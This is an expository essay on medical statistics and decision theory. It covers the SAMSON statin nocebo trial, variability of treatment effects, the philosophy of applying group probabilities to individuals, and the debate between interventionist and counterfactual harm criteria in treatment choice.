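People who get side effects from a drug often test whether it is the cause by stopping and restarting it. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can mislead. The trial, SAMSON, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received 12 monthly bottles in random order. Four contained a statin, four a placebo, and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app.

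The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. So taking tablets caused symptoms, but the placebo raised the score about 90 per cent as much as the statin did. The nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm. The earlier statin trial by Herrett and colleagues had no months without tablets, so it could not separate this effect from aches the participants would have had anyway.

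After patients stopped the tablets, their symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50 per cent of occasions for the statin and 60 per cent for the placebo. A patient who felt better so soon after stopping a statin would blame the drug. People also tend to stop when their symptoms are at their worst and restart when they feel well, so symptoms that fluctuate on their own will usually improve after stopping and get worse after restarting.

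The trial was originally meant to measure, for each participant, the share of their statin symptoms that the placebo also caused. These individual ratios turned out to be unusable. For example, someone who scores 5.0 without tablets, 5.1 on the statin and 7.0 on the placebo has a ratio of 2.0/0.1, or 2,000 per cent. Some participants had fewer symptoms on the statin than without tablets. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95 per cent interval from −62.3 to 66.7, so Howard and colleagues pooled everyone's scores before calculating the 90 per cent.

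Participants still learned from their own records. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes two who had symptoms whether or not they took tablets, and two whose old symptoms never came back during the trial. After discussing their results with the trial staff, half of the 60 went back on statins. None had intended to, but without a comparison group we don't know how many would have restarted without the trial. The pooled result also doesn't rule out that a few people really do react to the drug. One participant had no symptoms in the first statin month but extreme symptoms in the second and third, and dropped out, leaving too little evidence to tell whether the statin was the cause.

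### What equal spread in ordinary trials can show

Repeated trials are rare, so some researchers look for indirect evidence in ordinary ones. If a drug helps some people much more than others, outcomes should usually vary more on the drug than on placebo. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, compared the spread of depression scores on antidepressants and on placebo in 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the standard deviations was 0.98 for final scores (95 per cent interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes in score (0.99 to 1.02). They conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

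Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, also found a ratio very close to 1 across 169 trials. But both teams drew on the same collection of trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

If the drug lowered everyone's score by the same amount, scores would be equally spread with and without it. But equal spread does not prove that the drug did this. One reason is that modest differences in effect barely change the total spread. Suppose scores without the drug have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the simulation by Munkholm and colleagues. If effects vary independently of those scores, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the standard deviation on the drug is √(8² + 1.6²), or 8.16. The ratio is 1.02, which is inside the interval for changes in score. Yet because the average effect is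 about 2 points, a patient whose effect is one standard deviation above average would gain nine times as much as a patient one standard deviation below it.

Second, effects may depend on how patients would have done without the drug. If the patients who would have ended up most depressed also gain the most, the drug pulls their scores towards everyone else's, which can cancel the extra spread. The variance on the drug equals the variance without it, plus the variance of the gains, minus twice their covariance with the untreated scores. For gains with a standard deviation of 4 points, the two variances are equal if the correlation is 0.25. Munkholm and colleagues accept that this could happen but think it unlikely, because the covariance has to take exactly the right value. However, the correlation in this example is modest, and it only has to be close enough to 0.25 for the ratio to fall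 within the interval.

Their advice still seems sensible as a starting point. Without repeated data on a patient, the formula gives all the weight to the average. It does this because ordinary trials reveal little about individual patients, so it would be a mistake to tell a patient that researchers have found the effect to be the same for everyone.

### Relations across people and relations within one person

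Psychologists face a related problem when they study how two things vary together, such as stress and sleep. For example, three typists might each be observed on a slow day and a fast day.

| Typist | Slow day | Fast day |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 words a minute, 7 errors | 40 words a minute, 9 errors |
| Office worker | 50 words a minute, 4 errors | 60 words a minute, 6 errors |
| Professional | 70 words a minute, 1 error | 80 words a minute, 3 errors |

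Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more skilled, but each typist makes two more errors on a fast day. A model trained on one day's record from each of thousands of typists could correctly predict that fast typists are accurate. But if the beginner sped up on the model's advice, they would make more errors.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that the relation between two variables across people matches the relation within each person only if the same process governs everybody and does not change over time. Statisticians call such a process ergodic. Most psychological processes are probably not ergodic, because people differ from one another, and they learn, age and recover.

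In 2018, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus compared variation within individuals with variation across the group, using six samples of people who had each answered the same questions many times. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that the variance was up to four times larger within individuals. Fear and avoidance always went together across people, but the relation varied much more within individuals, and a small share of them were more likely to approach something when they were afraid. The same article describes work by Molenaar and Campbell in which personality questionnaires did not have the same structure within each person over time as they have across people. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives an example from biology. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the relation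 between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, conclude that psychologists are not justified in applying group results to individuals, and should examine how many people show an effect. Counting people helps correct averages that describe almost nobody, but it has the weakness that Senn found in responder labels. In the asthma example, 36 per cent of patients failed to show an effect that all of them had. Some of the negative correlations between fear and avoidance may also be chance results, since each comes from a limited record of one person.

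Senn's defence of the average and the psychologists' criticism of it mostly concern different averages, so they conflict less than they seem to. A randomised trial estimates the average of a treatment's effects on individual people, which is a suitable starting point for any one of them. A correlation across people may not describe what happens within anyone, as with the typists. In that case, a system that started from the correlation would eventually correct the error by giving it less weight as personal data accumulated, but its first advice would point in the wrong direction.

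### Where repetition does not help

A treatment can be tested repeatedly in one person only if the outcome can recur. Araujo and colleagues say that N-of-1 trials generally need a long-term condition and a treatment whose effects wear off. A 2026 review, *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, lists problems in kidney medicine that suit these trials, including itching, restless legs and high blood pressure that resists treatment. Ruth could take a statin in some months and not in others and measure her cholesterol each time, which would show quite accurately how far the drug lowers it in her. But a first heart attack can happen only once, so she would still need trials in other people to estimate how much the lower cholesterol reduces her risk of one.

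Many choices also come only once. A patient deciding on an operation has no earlier operations of the same kind to compare, so n is zero and the formula returns the population average. The patient's history can still help by placing them in a narrower group, but then we are again estimating an effect from people who resemble them.

Other treatments have effects that persist after they stop. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg, and a quarter of that effect persists through the following placebo period. A comparison in which the drug came first will show a difference of only 6 mmHg. Repeating this comparison makes the average more precise, but it will still be too low. Senn advises leaving enough time between treatments and measuring only towards the end of each period, because statistical corrections for carry-over depend on implausible assumptions. Waiting doesn't always work.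 *Response heterogeneity* points out that the effects of psychological therapy may never wear off, and a patient can hardly unlearn a useful way of handling panic. Antidepressants take weeks to work and can cause long withdrawal effects, which is partly why Munkholm and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence.

People also change after the trial is over. The weighting formula assumes that a patient's treatment effect is the same now as when we measured it. If the correlation across people between the effect then and the effect now is instead 0.5, with the same average and spread, the best weight on the old data is half of what the formula gives. With B = 4 and W = 16, the weight for sixteen comparisons falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and no amount of old data could raise it above 0.5. New observations would help, but they go out of date quickly if the person changes quickly.

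## Why a frequency in a group is a reason in a single case

Suppose an operation succeeded in 96 per cent of earlier patients. That seems an obvious reason for a new patient to have it, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why the other patients' results should matter to her, because she will have the operation only once and it will either work or fail.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce posed the problem in 1878, in "The Doctrine of Chances". A man must draw one card from either a pack of 25 red cards and one black or a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce took a probability to be the share of successes in an endless series of similar cases, and this man will draw only once. If he draws the black card from the mostly red pack, it will not comfort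 him that most such draws would have gone well.

Peirce still held this view in a lecture that survives as *MS 472 (1903)*. He thought it was a good argument to tell a lady afraid of steamers that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger. But he thought it would be "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of chances teaches what is wise in an individual case. If so, it is unclear what makes the first argument a good one.

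### Caring about everyone who draws

Peirce pointed out that a person faces only a limited number of risks in a lifetime, so nobody can be certain that their own luck will even out. He concluded that reasoning from probabilities makes sense only for people whose interests extend to an unlimited community. The man with the cards can reason this way without being that selfless, as long as he recognises that someone who cared equally about all possible cases would choose the mostly red pack, and does the same.

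Suppose 1,000 people each draw once. If they all use the mostly red pack, we expect about 962 of them to be happy, compared with 38 if they all use the other, so the community does better if everyone uses the mostly red pack. But each person's choice affects only that person's card. If one man switches to the other pack, the expected number of happy people falls by 24/26, or about 0.92, entirely because his own chance falls by that amount. He therefore has to accept that a change in the chance of a single outcome matters, which is what the appeal to the community was meant to explain.

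Putnam's simpler objection, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, is that someone facing torture would choose the better pack mainly to avoid it. He admits that the good of mankind would not be on his mind.

### One long series of bets

Reichenbach also thought that probabilities were frequencies, but he tried to justify the choice without altruism. In *Probability and Induction* (1938), he imagines a doctor who tells us that a close friend will probably die of tuberculosis. We want to know about our friend, but the doctor's figure describes a class of patients. Reichenbach answers that we should still act on it, because believing such predictions whenever we meet them will spare us many disappointments.

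Reichenbach calls a judgment of this kind a posit. We treat a statement as true in order to act, much as a gambler backs a horse, without claiming that it is true. We judge how good the posit is by the frequency in the class. *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* describes the probability of a single event as a "fictitious property" that we transfer to it from the class. What we should do also depends on the stakes. If there is a one-in-three chance that a friend will arrive by train, we should go to the station, because leaving the friend stranded is much worse than a wasted trip. If the chance is one in a hundred, we can stay at home.

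Reichenbach answers the problem of unrepeatable choices by putting them in a series with all our other actions, such as ringing a doorbell or posting a letter. Someone who always follows the probabilities will succeed more often over the whole series.

This works well for small, frequent choices, but it doesn't help the man with the cards. Suppose he makes 10,000 choices in his life, and 9,000 of them turn out well if he follows the probabilities. Choosing the wrong pack once would lower the expected number of successes by less than one, which hardly matters if we only count successes. If we weight them by importance, the card outweighs everything else in his life, so the total depends on that one draw.

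### Where the explanation stops

Putnam points out that if long-run success is our reason to follow the probabilities, then, oddly, a person near the end of life, with few choices left, would have less reason to follow them than a young person. Telling such a person that the better option will probably work only repeats the advice. Putnam concludes that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which we can't derive from expectations about the long run or from concern for other people. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of a spade hitting bedrock to say that he has no further explanation, though he allows that someone may find one later.

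The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle could serve as this foundation (*A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, 1980). Under this principle, if we know that an outcome has chance x, we should believe to degree x that it will happen, unless we have information about the outcome that goes beyond its chance. In symbols, C(A | X and E) = x, where C stands for reasonable initial degrees of belief, X is the statement that the chance of A is x, and E is any other evidence that the rule allows.

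In Lewis's example, we are certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on its next toss, even though it has an off-centre weight and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. We should then be 50 per cent confident of heads, because the past tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance. A glimpse of the coin after it has landed, however, would be the kind of information the rule excludes.

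The man with the cards should therefore be 25/26 confident of drawing red from the better pack, whether he will draw once or many times. Both packs offer the same two outcomes, so the one with the higher chance of happiness is better for him whether he is cautious or reckless, and he doesn't need to calculate expected utility to choose it. Few medical decisions are this simple. An operation might offer a large chance of relief and a small chance of death, while refusing it means certain but bearable pain. Two sensible people could disagree about which to choose.

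The Principal Principle is that we should let chances guide our beliefs, but it does not explain why, so Putnam's question remains unanswered. Appleby (2004), in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, avoids the step from group to individual by treating probabilities as logical constructs that apply directly to single events. But as Hájek argued about such views, we still need a reason to match our beliefs to one frequency rather than another.

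That choice matters for Ruth because her 8 per cent is a frequency among women with similar records, whereas the Principal Principle concerns chances. Even if she has good grounds to adopt 8 per cent as her degree of belief, she also has to accept that a better chance of getting what she wants is worth having. Putnam is probably right that nothing more basic supports this.

### When expected utility gives the best total

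It is easier to justify following the probabilities across a whole set of cases, and the set need not be infinite. Höltgen proves this in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Suppose the predictions are calibrated, so that they add up to the number of events, on every set of cases that share the same utility if the event occurs, and on every set that share the same utility if it does not. Then the expected total equals the actual total:

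Σ[pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ[yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)].

Here pᵢ is the prediction for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The utilities of those two results are uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0).

The cases in which the event would have a utility of −4 contribute −4 times the number of events to the actual total, and −4 times the sum of the predictions to the expected total. Calibration makes these two amounts equal. The same holds for every other utility, so the totals match. If the predictions are calibrated in this way for each of several policies, the policy with the highest expected total also has the highest actual total.

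For example, ten patients have had minor surgery, and a hospital must decide who stays overnight. It predicts a 20 per cent risk of bleeding for five patients and a 60 per cent risk for the other five. One patient in the first group and three in the second bleed. A night in hospital lowers a patient's utility by 1 unit, whether or not she bleeds. Bleeding at home lowers it by 4. Staying doesn't change who bleeds.

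| Policy | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | −10 | −10 |
| Everyone goes home | −16 | −16 |
| Only the high-risk patients stay | −9 | −9 |
| Only the low-risk patients stay | −17 | −17 |

For a patient with risk p, going home loses 4p units on average, so staying has the higher expected utility if p is above 0.25. This is the third policy, which has the best total of the four. Keeping only the four patients who bled would have reduced the loss to 4 units. But Höltgen notes that to compare every possible combination of decisions (1,024 here), we would need predictions that are all 0 or 1 and always right.

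The result depends heavily on calibration. If two of the low-risk patients had bled, the third policy's total would have been 13 units, and keeping everyone in hospital would have been better. Even if each low-risk patient has an independent 20 per cent chance of bleeding, exactly one of the five will bleed only 41 per cent of the time, and two or more will bleed 26 per cent of the time. The policy is much safer for a hospital with 5,000 such patients, which can expect about 1,000 of them to bleed, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. Sending them home would be worse only if more than 1,250 bled.

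### Whose total it is

A low-risk patient who goes home has an expected loss of 0.8 units, which is smaller than the certain loss of 1 from staying, but she will actually lose either 4 or nothing. She might reasonably prefer the certain loss to a one-in-five chance of losing 4. The hospital has less reason for such caution, because its average loss over thousands of such patients will be close to 0.8. Höltgen mentions this asymmetry between doctor and patient and compares it to insurance.

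Höltgen also extends the result to predictions that give a range. If we know only that a low-risk patient's chance of bleeding is between 10 and 30 per cent, her average loss from going home is between 0.4 and 1.2 units. Someone who wants to minimise the worst possible average loss would stay. A hospital that has checked the 20 per cent figure on thousands of patients doesn't need such a wide range.

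Höltgen's doubt about relying on calibration for a few grave choices applies most strongly to the card player. The theorem's approximate version permits a smaller gap between the predicted and actual numbers of events when the utility is larger. Nothing else in the player's life has the same value as eternal happiness, so his draw forms a set of one, and a prediction of 25/26 can't be calibrated on a single draw. Höltgen's result therefore doesn't solve Peirce's puzzle.

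Höltgen's formula also adds up one person's utilities, so a hospital that uses it for many patients assumes that their losses are comparable and that one patient's gain can make up for another's loss. The patient who bled at home doesn't benefit from the other four having slept in their own beds. The hospital can tell her that going home was the better bet for her too, but only if she weighs risks as it does. It could ask each low-risk patient beforehand whether she wants to stay. Even if all five chose to stay, the total in the example would fall only from −9 to −10.

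### Doing without a number for the individual

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, doubts that moral principles should refer to such numbers. The paper is mainly about risks that people impose on others. According to many moral theories, we may drive a car or walk a dog because the risk of serious harm is small enough, which suggests that we can find out how large that risk is.

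Burri imagines the owner of Faustus, a good-natured pit bull who lives in a crowded city and is nearly always on a leash. From national statistics, the owner estimates about 1.4 accidents per million hours of dog-walking. She multiplies this by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then divides by five for her experience, by two for the dog's temperament and by two again for the leash. The adjustments cancel out, and she has no evidence for any of them. She could look for studies of each factor, but that might take a very long time. If she uses the national average, she ignores facts that she believes are relevant.

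Burri thinks a careful reasoner in this position would decline to give a number. If permissibility depended on the number, there would often be no fact about whether someone may walk a dog, which Burri finds implausible. The owner may know exactly which facts matter and still have no data on how much they matter, so this is not quite the reference class problem.

Burri thinks we should follow society's rules of care, such as leash laws, as long as they rest on good data about the whole population. People could depart from a rule when its purpose clearly doesn't fit their case. A retired police dog handler might skip a compulsory beginners' course, while a novice should not adopt an aggressive dog he can't hold, even if he obeys the leash law. Burri expects the criticism to apply to other decisions under uncertainty, which would include Ruth's.

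A defender of individual risks can reply that we rarely need an exact figure. Burri partly agrees. If the average risk is acceptable and a dog owner is safer than average in every respect, her risk is acceptable too. Burri thinks this method fails when some facts raise the risk and others lower it. But a rough range can still be enough if it is far from the threshold for acceptable risk. In an example Burri quotes from James Lenman, a careful driver imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the locals, and a man who sets off explosions in his kitchen imposes a one-in-ten risk on his neighbours. Even if both figures were wrong by a factor of 100, the explosions would probably still be more dangerous than the driving.

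Burri also accepts that an average can guide a single choice without describing the individual. Suppose mountain lions attack 95 per cent of the time when someone approaches their cubs, because most lions almost always attack and a few gentle ones almost never do. No lion has a 95 per cent chance of attacking, but the figure is an excellent reason to stay away. Burri therefore seems to concede most of what a doctor needs to use group frequencies. Burri's argument is a good reason to tell patients that a figure is not fully tailored to them, but a weaker reason to leave the figure out.

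Suppose Ruth's 8 per cent leaves out her father's early heart attack. That fact raises her risk, so her doctor can treat 8 per cent as a minimum, which is already above the guideline's threshold of 5 per cent. If she also exercises far more than most women her age, which lowers her risk, 8 per cent is no longer a minimum, but the doctor might still reasonably doubt that her risk is below 5 per cent. Burri's objection is stronger for a woman whose calculated risk is 5.2 per cent, because even a small unmeasured adjustment could change the advice.

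## Expected benefit or avoidance of harm

A doctor who recommends a statin because it lowers Ruth's risk of a heart attack or stroke from 8 to 6 per cent is comparing the expected outcomes with and without it. But the pill may also cause strokes in some women like her while preventing heart attacks or strokes in a larger number. A trial can't rule out that it causes strokes in as many as 6 in 100. Statisticians disagree about whether this possibility is a further reason against a treatment once the expected outcomes have been compared.

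The interventionist criterion ranks treatments only by the outcomes expected under each. If all that matters is whether patients recover, it recommends a treatment whenever the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) on recovery is positive. The counterfactual criterion also considers what would have happened to the same patient under the treatment not given, so it can count a death as worse if the patient would have survived without the treatment.

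### Why harm might count separately

In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl use counterfactuals to argue that doctors would ideally treat only the patients who recover because of the treatment. Treating someone who would recover anyway is wasteful, and treating someone who would recover only without treatment is harmful. Since nobody can identify these patients in advance, Mueller and Pearl judge a treatment by its probabilities of benefit and harm, which are the shares of patients it helps and hurts.

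Suppose a trial finds that 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10 patients in 100 and kill another 10.

Records of ordinary care can help to show which is true. If everyone survives when patients choose for themselves, they must somehow be choosing the option that keeps them alive, so the drug must affect some of them. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug would not have saved anyone in either group, and since its average effect is zero, it can't have killed anyone either. Mueller and Pearl note that the results needn't be this extreme. If the survival rate in ordinary care differs at all from the rate in the trial, the drug must affect some people.

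In their main example, 49 per cent of each sex recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. The same kind of reasoning shows that the treatment harms no women but 21 men in 100. A doctor who treats only when benefit is more than three times as likely as harm would therefore treat the women but not the men, whose 49 per cent chance of benefit is less than three times their 21 per cent chance of harm.

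### What the rule costs in recoveries

Dawid and Senn object that this rule leaves fewer people well. Of 1,000 such men who need help, 490 recover if doctors treat them all and 210 recover if doctors treat none.

The objection holds generally. The expected number of recoveries in a group is the number expected if nobody took the treatment, plus the sum of the CATEs of the patients who take it. Each treated patient raises the total if their CATE is positive and lowers it if negative. So no rule that uses the same information can produce more expected recoveries than treating only the patients with a positive CATE. Dawid and Senn object to accepting fewer recoveries, finding it "hard to construe this as ethical".

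Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the same point about deaths in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. They write that when policy-makers follow a counterfactual criterion, "in general, more people will die". They expect its defenders to answer that not all deaths are equal. In the men's example, treating everyone helps 490 men and stops 210 others from recovering, and someone might accept 280 fewer recoveries to avoid hurting those 210. But Sarvet and Stensrud note that we can almost never tell whether a particular patient was one of those hurt, so we can't observe whether the policy achieved its aim.

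The two criteria don't always conflict. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) calculates how much extra weight a doctor can put on harm and still be sure that treatment is justified. If harm counts 1 + λ times as much as benefit, treatment is justified when the average effect is greater than λ times the probability of harm. The average effect is 0.28, and with trial data alone the probability of harm could be as high as 0.21, so λ must be below 0.28/0.21, or about 1.33. In another of Dawid and Senn's examples, records of ordinary care reduce the highest possible probability of harm to 0.12, which raises the limit to about 2.33. Dawid and Senn had suggested that weighing harm against benefit could reverse the interventionist decision in that example, but it can't if harm counts three times as much as benefit (λ = 2), the weight they had used for the men.

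When the data don't settle whether to treat, a doctor who uses the counterfactual criterion needs a further rule. Suppose only the trial data are available and harm again counts three times as much as benefit. Treating 100 patients then scores between +28, if it harms nobody, and −14, if it harms 21, while treating nobody scores 0. A doctor who wants the best worst case would withhold the treatment, but one who wants to minimise the largest possible mistake would give it, because wrongly withholding it could lose 28 points and wrongly giving it only 14. Sarvet and Stensrud note that such rules can disagree even with unlimited data, and that someone who follows the interventionist criterion doesn't have to choose between them.

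### Finding the same harm without counterfactuals

A stronger argument than the weighting of harm is Mueller and Pearl's claim that an interventionist, seeing the same positive average effect in both sexes, would miss the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the records of ordinary care. An interventionist can use them too, by treating a patient's own preference for or against the treatment as another feature.

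| Men | Share of all men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| Don't want it | 30% | 0% | 70% | −70 points |

In the table, the treatment harms the men who don't want it, and a doctor can identify these men by asking. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, if the trial and the ordinary records cover comparable people, a counterfactual analysis can establish that a treatment hurts somebody in exactly the cases where an interventionist analysis finds a group that does worse with it.

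This follows from the bounds on harm. The minimum harm consistent with the data in any group is above zero only if fewer people recover with the treatment than without it. The minimum for all the men is the sum of the minimums for the two groups, so it is above zero only if the treatment has a negative average effect in at least one group.

This answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect the danger. The two criteria still aren't equivalent, because the theorem is about proving that some harm exists and doesn't settle how much weight to give it. Suppose a man arrives unconscious and nobody knows whether he would want the treatment. Dawid and Senn would treat him, since 49 per cent of such men recover with the treatment and 21 per cent without it. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would not treat him.

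### Half the credit for a life saved

Gelman and Mikhaeil use their Russian roulette example to test the idea that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If the two guns are independent, switching from the six-chamber gun to the seven-chamber one saves the player in 6 of 42 cases and kills the player in 5.

Suppose we give half credit for a life saved by switching but count a death caused by switching in full. Over 42 cases, switching scores 0.5 × 6 − 5 = −2, an average of −1/21 per case. Under this rule, the six-chamber gun is the better choice, although it is more likely to kill the player.

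Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this result by using each player's chance of survival instead of fixed outcomes. Switching then raises every player's chance by 1/42 and makes nobody worse off, so the gain is still 1/84 if benefits count for half. They conclude that we can assume fixed outcomes or weight harm more heavily than benefit, but should not do both.

### Three treatments that beat one another in a circle

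A different difficulty appears when there are more than two treatments. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. Their example uses invented probabilities and six possible outcomes, which are, from worst to best, death, tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics, tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

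| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1/6) | Latent infection (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Resistant to strong antibiotics (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Resistant to weak antibiotics (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

Suppose doctors compare two treatments at a time and choose the one that is better for more patients.

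1. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, who would be worse off with no treatment. Some of the others might have died untreated. So strong antibiotics are better than nothing for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients.
2. Half the patients would develop the most resistant infection on strong antibiotics, and they would do better on weak ones. Some of the others might be cured without side effects. So weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3.
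3. With no treatment, 5/6 of patients keep a latent infection. With weak antibiotics, 5/6 develop a resistant one. At least 2/3 must be in both groups, so no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6.

A hospital that followed the evidence one trial at a time could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that is worse than nothing for most patients. The first two comparisons tie only in the extreme case where patients who do badly on one treatment do as well as possible on the other.

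Sawant and Stensrud explain that the circle arises because the comparisons ignore how much better or worse an outcome is. A patient who avoids death counts the same as one who avoids nausea. The interventionist criterion can't produce a circle, because it gives each treatment one expected utility and ranks the treatments by that number.

Somebody has to choose the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics score 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses: strong antibiotics score 5, weak ones 5.8 and no treatment 6.7. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, but the second treats drug resistance as much worse than a latent infection. Sawant and Stensrud say that for any order of the three treatments, some acceptable scale would support it.

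Weighting harm more heavily has its own problem, because it can make a doctor keep an option only because it is already standard, which is a poor reason to give it to a patient. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the doctor can't justify switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, which are better for at most 2/3 of patients, or from strong antibiotics to no treatment, which is better for at most half.

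### Preferences over everything that could have happened

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), the economist Tomasz Strzalecki and the statisticians Benedikt Koch and Kosuke Imai defend counterfactual preferences against the charge of incoherence. They start from the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility. Someone who satisfies these axioms can compare any two options, and their preferences never form a cycle. Mixing both options with the same third one doesn't reverse a preference, and tiny changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in preference.

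Counterfactual preferences can break these axioms if we describe an option only by its actual outcomes. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki instead describe an option by the treatment given and the outcomes the patient would have had under each treatment. Counterfactual preferences then satisfy all four axioms. In the tuberculosis example, "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" become different options, so the three comparisons no longer form a circle.

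A doctor who can offer all three treatments can also compare them at once. Suppose the doctor scores each treatment by how many of the other two it beats for the patient, and assumes that outcomes under different treatments are independent. On average, giving nothing scores highest at 1.11, followed by strong antibiotics at 1.00 and weak ones at 0.89. But if weak antibiotics did not exist, strong antibiotics would score highest, because they would be better than no treatment for 7/12 of patients. The doctor's choice between nothing and strong antibiotics therefore depends on whether weak ones are available, even though the doctor would never prescribe them. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki accept that counterfactual preferences can depend on the other options in this way.

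Their theorem shows that such preferences can be consistent, but they can still be unwise. Someone can satisfy every axiom while preferring the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill them. Even with the theorem, the hospital that compares treatments one trial at a time would end up with weak antibiotics. In a May 2026 blog post on *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Gelman welcomed the attempt to clear up the issue but still did not see the appeal of counterfactual utilities.

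Koch, Imai and Strzalecki try to show the appeal by applying the roulette numbers to a judge's decision about bail. The judge can release someone who is awaiting trial or require cash bail, which may mean detention for a person who can't pay. Without bail, 5/6 of arrestees avoid a new arrest before trial, compared with 6/7 with bail. If a person's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14 per cent of people and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge might well think it worse for the state to cause a crime than to fail to prevent one, and so prefer release despite the slightly higher rate of new arrests.

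The judge's preference seems reasonable, but it may not need a counterfactual explanation. A judge who thinks bail burdens everybody can subtract a fixed amount of utility for imposing it. Any amount above 1/42 of the value of avoiding a new arrest favours release, and this judge needs only the two rates. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki themselves mention that a standard utility can include such a deduction.

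The counterfactual judge also needs to know what share of people bail pushes into crime. The 12 per cent figure comes from assuming independence, but with the same two rates the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 14 per cent. Under the half-credit rule, bail is the better choice if the figure is below 1 in 42 (about 2.4 per cent), and release is better if it is higher.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also question Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution to the roulette problem. The half-credit rule has different versions that agree when every outcome is certain. One version is 0.5(1 − p₀)p₁ − p₀(1 − p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of survival with the six-chamber and seven-chamber guns. With chances of 5/6 and 6/7, it again gives −1/21. So replacing fixed outcomes with chances doesn't solve the problem unless we also decide how to apply the rule to chances.

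### Which preferences a trial can serve

In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) prove that additive criteria are the only counterfactual criteria that can always be estimated from a trial. An additive criterion scores each potential outcome separately and adds up the scores, so it doesn't depend on how a patient's outcomes pair up, which ordinary data don't show.

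For example, we could give one point if a patient recovers and subtract half a point if the same patient would have recovered under the other option. If 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it, treating 100 patients scores 49 − 10.5 = 38.5, and not treating them scores 21 − 24.5 = −3.5. The difference between the scores is 42, which is 1.5 times the difference of 28 in recoveries. The half-point penalty makes the gap larger but can never change which option scores higher.

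Koch and Imai prove that this holds generally. With two options, every additive criterion ranks policies the same way as some interventionist criterion. So when a doctor is choosing between treatment and no treatment, any counterfactual criterion that a trial can always evaluate leads only to decisions an interventionist could also reach.

This changes with three or more options. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, order supervision or order detention, and who regrets a harsh decision if a milder one would have been enough. Suppose that a new crime counts as a loss of 100 units, supervision as 10 and detention as 45, and that detention prevents all crime. The judge adds 50 units for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. The table gives the expected loss for two invented arrestees who each have a 50 per cent chance of committing a crime under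 supervision.

| | Chance of crime if released | Release | Supervision | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrestee | 90% | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Second arrestee | 65% | 65 | 60 | 62.5 |

The judge detains the first arrestee and supervises the second. An interventionist with a fixed utility for each decision and outcome could not make these two different choices. The second arrestee has the same chance of crime as the first under supervision, and the same chance under detention, so whichever of those decisions was better for one would be better for the other. Because the regret is additive, the judge needs to know only the crime rate under each option, not how one person's outcomes under different options are related.

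### Whose weight on harm

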